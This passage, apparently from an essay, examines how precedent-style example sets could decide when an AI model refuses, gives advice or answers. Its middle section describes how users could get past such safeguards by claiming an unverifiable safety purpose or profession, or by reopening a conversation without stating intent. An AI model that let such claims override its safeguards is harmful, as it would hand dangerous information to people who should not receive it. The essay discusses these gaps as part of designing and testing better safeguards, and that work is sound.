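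Real systems also have more than two responses; there were five in Feng and colleagues' workshops. The middle ones, such as general advice, could be points on a scale from refusing to answering fully, with past examples limiting a new response to a range. A follow-up question falls outside that scale and makes sense when a missing fact could change what the examples require. If a user who may be a minor asks for public information, the assistant should ask the user's age, because the examples require it to answer an adult but don't settle whether it should answer a minor. If the user has also stated an intent to harm, the assistant must refuse whatever the user's age, so it has no reason to ask.

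### What the list of factors can miss

The system has to decide which factors a request contains before it can apply any example, and this factor ascription is no easier than it is in court. For example, "I'm going to kill that dog" may be a threat or a complaint about chewed shoes.

Users can also choose what to claim. A court can examine evidence of a party's profession or purpose, but an assistant often has only the user's word. In these models, an extra factor for answering never weakens the case for answering, so users lose nothing by claiming one. Suppose the developer adds an example in which the assistant tells an apparent minor about a dangerous substance, relying on the safety purpose alone. Any apparent minor with a similar request can then get an answer by claiming a safety purpose. This does not work under Example 3, because stated intent outweighs all three factors for answering,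 whatever else the user claims. However, a user can still start a new conversation and leave out the intent. For serious harms, developers should avoid examples that rely on a reason the assistant cannot check.

A factor missing from the list has no effect, even when it ought to decide the case. For example, a novelist might ask how her villain could kill a dog. If the assistant treats the villain's plan as stated intent, the three examples require a refusal. The developer can add "the request is for fiction" as a factor for answering. With seven factors, the examples settle 48 of 128 situations, and stated intent no longer forces a refusal when the request is for fiction. The developer then has to write new examples about fiction.

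Someone also has to decide whether the assistant may add factors itself. Courts do this when they distinguish precedents, but Alexander and Sherwin's objection applies fully to a capable language model, which could find a new difference in almost any request. It is safer for the assistant to follow the examples and report the difference to the developer, who can then revise the list of factors. Until the developer does so, some users will get the wrong response.

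Some factors can favor different outcomes depending on which other factors are present. A request for detailed instructions counts against answering when the subject is poison, but it hardly counts against someone trying to treat a poisoned dog. An adult's claim to be a vet supports answering, but the same claim from someone who writes like a ten-year-old suggests the user is lying. The models cannot represent this dependence directly. Under them, if the assistant must answer the child whose dog ate the chocolate, it must also answer a child who asks the same question and claims to be a vet. That is harmless here but would not be if the information were dangerous.

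Philosophers disagree about how common such reversals are, as Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit explain in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. Some hold that a reason always counts for the same side with the same weight, and others that a reason for an action in one context can be a reason against it in another. Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position, in which each reason has a default weight that other facts can increase, reduce or cancel. For example, signs that a user is a minor could cancel the weight of the user's claim to be a vet.

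A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines the best solutions found so far, estimates the weights from cases with known outcomes. The weights can then be applied to any new case with the same kinds of reasons. But other weights may fit the known cases equally well and give a different answer, so a single set of weights does not show whether the known cases require its answer, whereas the reason model does. Within the reason model, the best remedy is to add "apparent minor claims a profession" as a separate factor, as with hot and wet weather.

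### What a trained model does with the examples

Even with a good list, the calculation shows only what the examples entail. A language model that has read them, in training or in its instructions, may respond differently, because its response also depends on the rest of its training and on the wording of the request. It may not infer the developer's reasons from the examples. When Caputo wrote his essay, nobody had yet used a case repository to train or align a model, so he had no results from doing so to report.

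Chen and Zhang's experiment suggests that showing precedents to a decision-maker may not be enough. After marking the relevant precedents, people also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow from the ones they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based decisions. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed, and the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than the rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang tested free decisions only with people. The language model judged one precedent at a time, and a fixed procedure combined the outcomes.

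A developer can divide the work in a similar way. The language model identifies which factors are present in the request, and an ordinary program checks whether the examples force a response. The model then doesn't have to compare the cases itself, a task on which even GPT-5 made many mistakes with CATO's factors. The examples bind the assistant to the extent that it identifies the factors correctly.

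If the developer relies on training instead, testers can write several requests for each of the 40 situations that the three examples settle and check the model's responses. When a response is wrong, they can separately ask the model which factors the request contains. If it lists the right ones, the fault is probably in how it weighs them, although its answer may not reflect what produced the original response.

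Testers can also check whether the assistant is consistent across situations the examples leave undecided. Suppose it refuses to tell a vet who wants to keep her patients safe the exact dose at which an obscure drug becomes dangerous to dogs, then tells someone who has the same purpose but claims no profession. The three examples permit either response on its own, but no consistent set of priorities allows both.

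A system that handles each request independently will not detect this, because it does not treat its own earlier responses as precedents. The developer could review a sample of the responses to undecided requests and add to the set only those worth repeating, each with its reason. Recording every response as a precedent would solve the problem but create a worse one, because a single mistake would then constrain later responses.
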